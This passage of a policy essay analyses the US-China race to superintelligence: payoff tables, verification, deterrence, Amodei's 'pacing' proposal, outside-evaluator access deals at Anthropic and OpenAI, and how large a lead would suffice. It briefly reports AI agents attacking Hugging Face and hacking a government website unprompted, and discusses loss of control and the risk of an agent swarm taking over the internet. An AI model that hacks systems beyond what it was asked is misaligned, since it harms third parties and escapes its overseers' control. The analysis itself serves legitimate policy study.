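Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, China has every reason to attack an American project. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this:

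- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely for a project that needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers.
- China might believe it could still win. But then the race would be close, with no spare time for safety.

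The last possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes that a lead will leave time for caution, because a lead large enough to allow careful testing may also be large enough to provoke an attack. Espionage creates a similar dilemma. A rival that can steal the work will keep up, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly started military conflicts. This result is only suggestive, because the players didn't face the real consequences of starting a war.

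Winning the race would also be dangerous for the winner. A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman expect that only very rapid progress would produce such a system, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge enormous power over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup more likely to succeed, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won a race meant to protect it.

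They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing but rank the outcomes differently. The table shows the value of each outcome to one country. The numbers are illustrative, so only their order within a column is meaningful.

| Outcome | Katzke and Futerman | Racing advocates, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after adding the dangers of a joint race |
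|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing while the rival holds back is worth more than mutual restraint. Holding back therefore makes sense only if a joint race is dangerous and winning is also worth less than the advocates think. This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead would be decisive.

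With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If the payoff from racing while its rival holds back were 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Their conclusion holds only if racing alone is much worse than a shared pause, and a government that trusts its engineers may not believe that it is.

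They give another example that shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It will therefore build one. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse that choice, even if it didn't eliminate the risk.

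Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree, arguing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies should instead agree to make military systems visibly different, for example by using separate hardware for them. The models of 2026 support their objection, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were general models that were also good at hacking, and inspecting the buildings where they were trained would not have revealed this. Inspectors could still count chips and measure electricity, so a limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a limit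 on their purpose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes safety research less useful. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is also testing for danger, which achieves little if competition keeps developers from stopping when a test finds some.

### Would a lead be decisive?

All these forecasts depend on how badly a country would suffer if it came second. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that AGI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. To disarm one, an attacker would have to destroy or block almost all its weapons in an operation it could never rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with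 a far stronger economy and army couldn't safely invade a nuclear state. Delaney considers an attack in which miniature drones block missile launches with small explosions, and expects that dozens of warheads might survive it.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger to nuclear deterrence more seriously. They imagine AI that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. They describe other weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact but still let their owner subdue other countries, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. Fearon's argument is less reassuring here, because a government may be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a blackout that it can't confidently trace.

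It is also unclear how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI might be decisive against a country many generations behind but not against one a single generation behind. A country's robots and factories would limit how fast it could turn better software into weapons. Rivals can also steal or distill the leader's models. An explosion of AI-driven research could still open a very large gap, but whether one will happen is among the biggest uncertainties in the field.

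If no lead is decisive, a rival can wait, and a first mover gains less by rushing. But the rival's decision depends on whether it believes this. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Advocates who promise "complete dominance" therefore make the bid more dangerous, even if they are wrong.

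### Restraint as a first move

A first mover can also try to lead by holding back. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

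Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei says pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, rather than halting training.

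Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman supported the idea and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

Anthropic largely kept its promise. On 15 October, it announced that it was giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic became more flexible. But its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological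 and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, monitoring records and access to researchers |
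| Company's control over reports | No veto over findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's protection | It can publicly question redactions | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI's own wording supports him. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company is offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the needs of each evaluation, which is useful but less access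 than an employee has.

OpenAI therefore accepted part of Anthropic's norm, though Anthropic's example may not be the main reason. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed with five other companies in late September. Zvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. The company was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. ITPro reports that California sued it around the same time, citing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

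Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way for good practices to spread. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, competition for staff can push companies to accept a norm even while they race. But this is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. He also concedes staying ahead, which gives Anthropic more influence over others, speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's strategy encourages others both to race to superintelligence and to improve their safety.

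Neither set of agreements obliges anyone to slow down. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they can't stop it. In November Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and said Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps towards his proposals. So far, rivals have had a chance to copy Anthropic's openness to inspection, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay.

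### Washington and Beijing

Beijing rejected the call to slow down, and Washington refused to commit itself. In September, however, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue about AI. The American side announced the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese side called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

The channel could be valuable even if neither side slows down. ITPro reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, developers admitted to similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. If American AI agents accidentally hacked a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the American government. This would be especially dangerous if each side already expected the other to sabotage its AI projects. A quick explanation over the channel might prevent retaliation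 if the other side believed it.

In November the two governments also reached an understanding on human control of military decisions, according to Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary. It rests on his account rather than a written text, so outsiders can't tell which decisions it covers or what would break it. The understanding is evidence that the two governments can talk about the use of AI. But both could keep to it while training larger models as fast as they can, so it isn't evidence that either would accept a limit on building AI.

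### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he wants to make that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

A leading country can delay its progress by no more than the length of its lead without falling behind, however it spreads out the slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and cuts its speed by half while China continues as before. China catches up after a year, when the United States has made six months' progress instead of twelve. If the United States cuts its speed by only a quarter, it stays ahead for two years, but the total delay is still six months.

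Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. The gap in general ability may be larger, and the best Chinese model may not be open-weight. But if the lead over China is four to seven months, it would cover only a third to just over half of even a one-year delay. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from Chinese restraint.

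With fewer new American models to distill, China might slow down a little without meaning to, though GLM-5.3's progress suggests the effect would be small. China is less likely to slow down deliberately, since a leader that pauses can give the country behind it a reason to race, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Widening the lead also has drawbacks. Qian lists the usual proposals for doing it: stricter export controls, measures against distillation, and faster American progress, including through AI that improves itself. Self-improving AI is one of the two dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. Export controls do less direct harm to safety, but they give China more reason to distrust any American offer. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking Chinese cooperation.

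Qian doubts that a wider lead would satisfy anyone. She notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, has consistently shown China well behind, yet Americans keep saying that it is catching up or winning. They point to advantages that matter less than they seem to:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China is short of advanced chips to run on the rest.
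- Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China is said to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries train their base models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. This may be too dismissive, because Chinese models did narrow the gap in hacking during 2026, and a government that underestimated a rival's progress could suffer serious harm. But her question points to a weakness in the claim that a lead makes restraint possible. The United States already has a lead and hasn't agreed to slow down. Its leaders can always decide they need a few more months unless they say in advance how many months' lead would be enough,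 and on which test.
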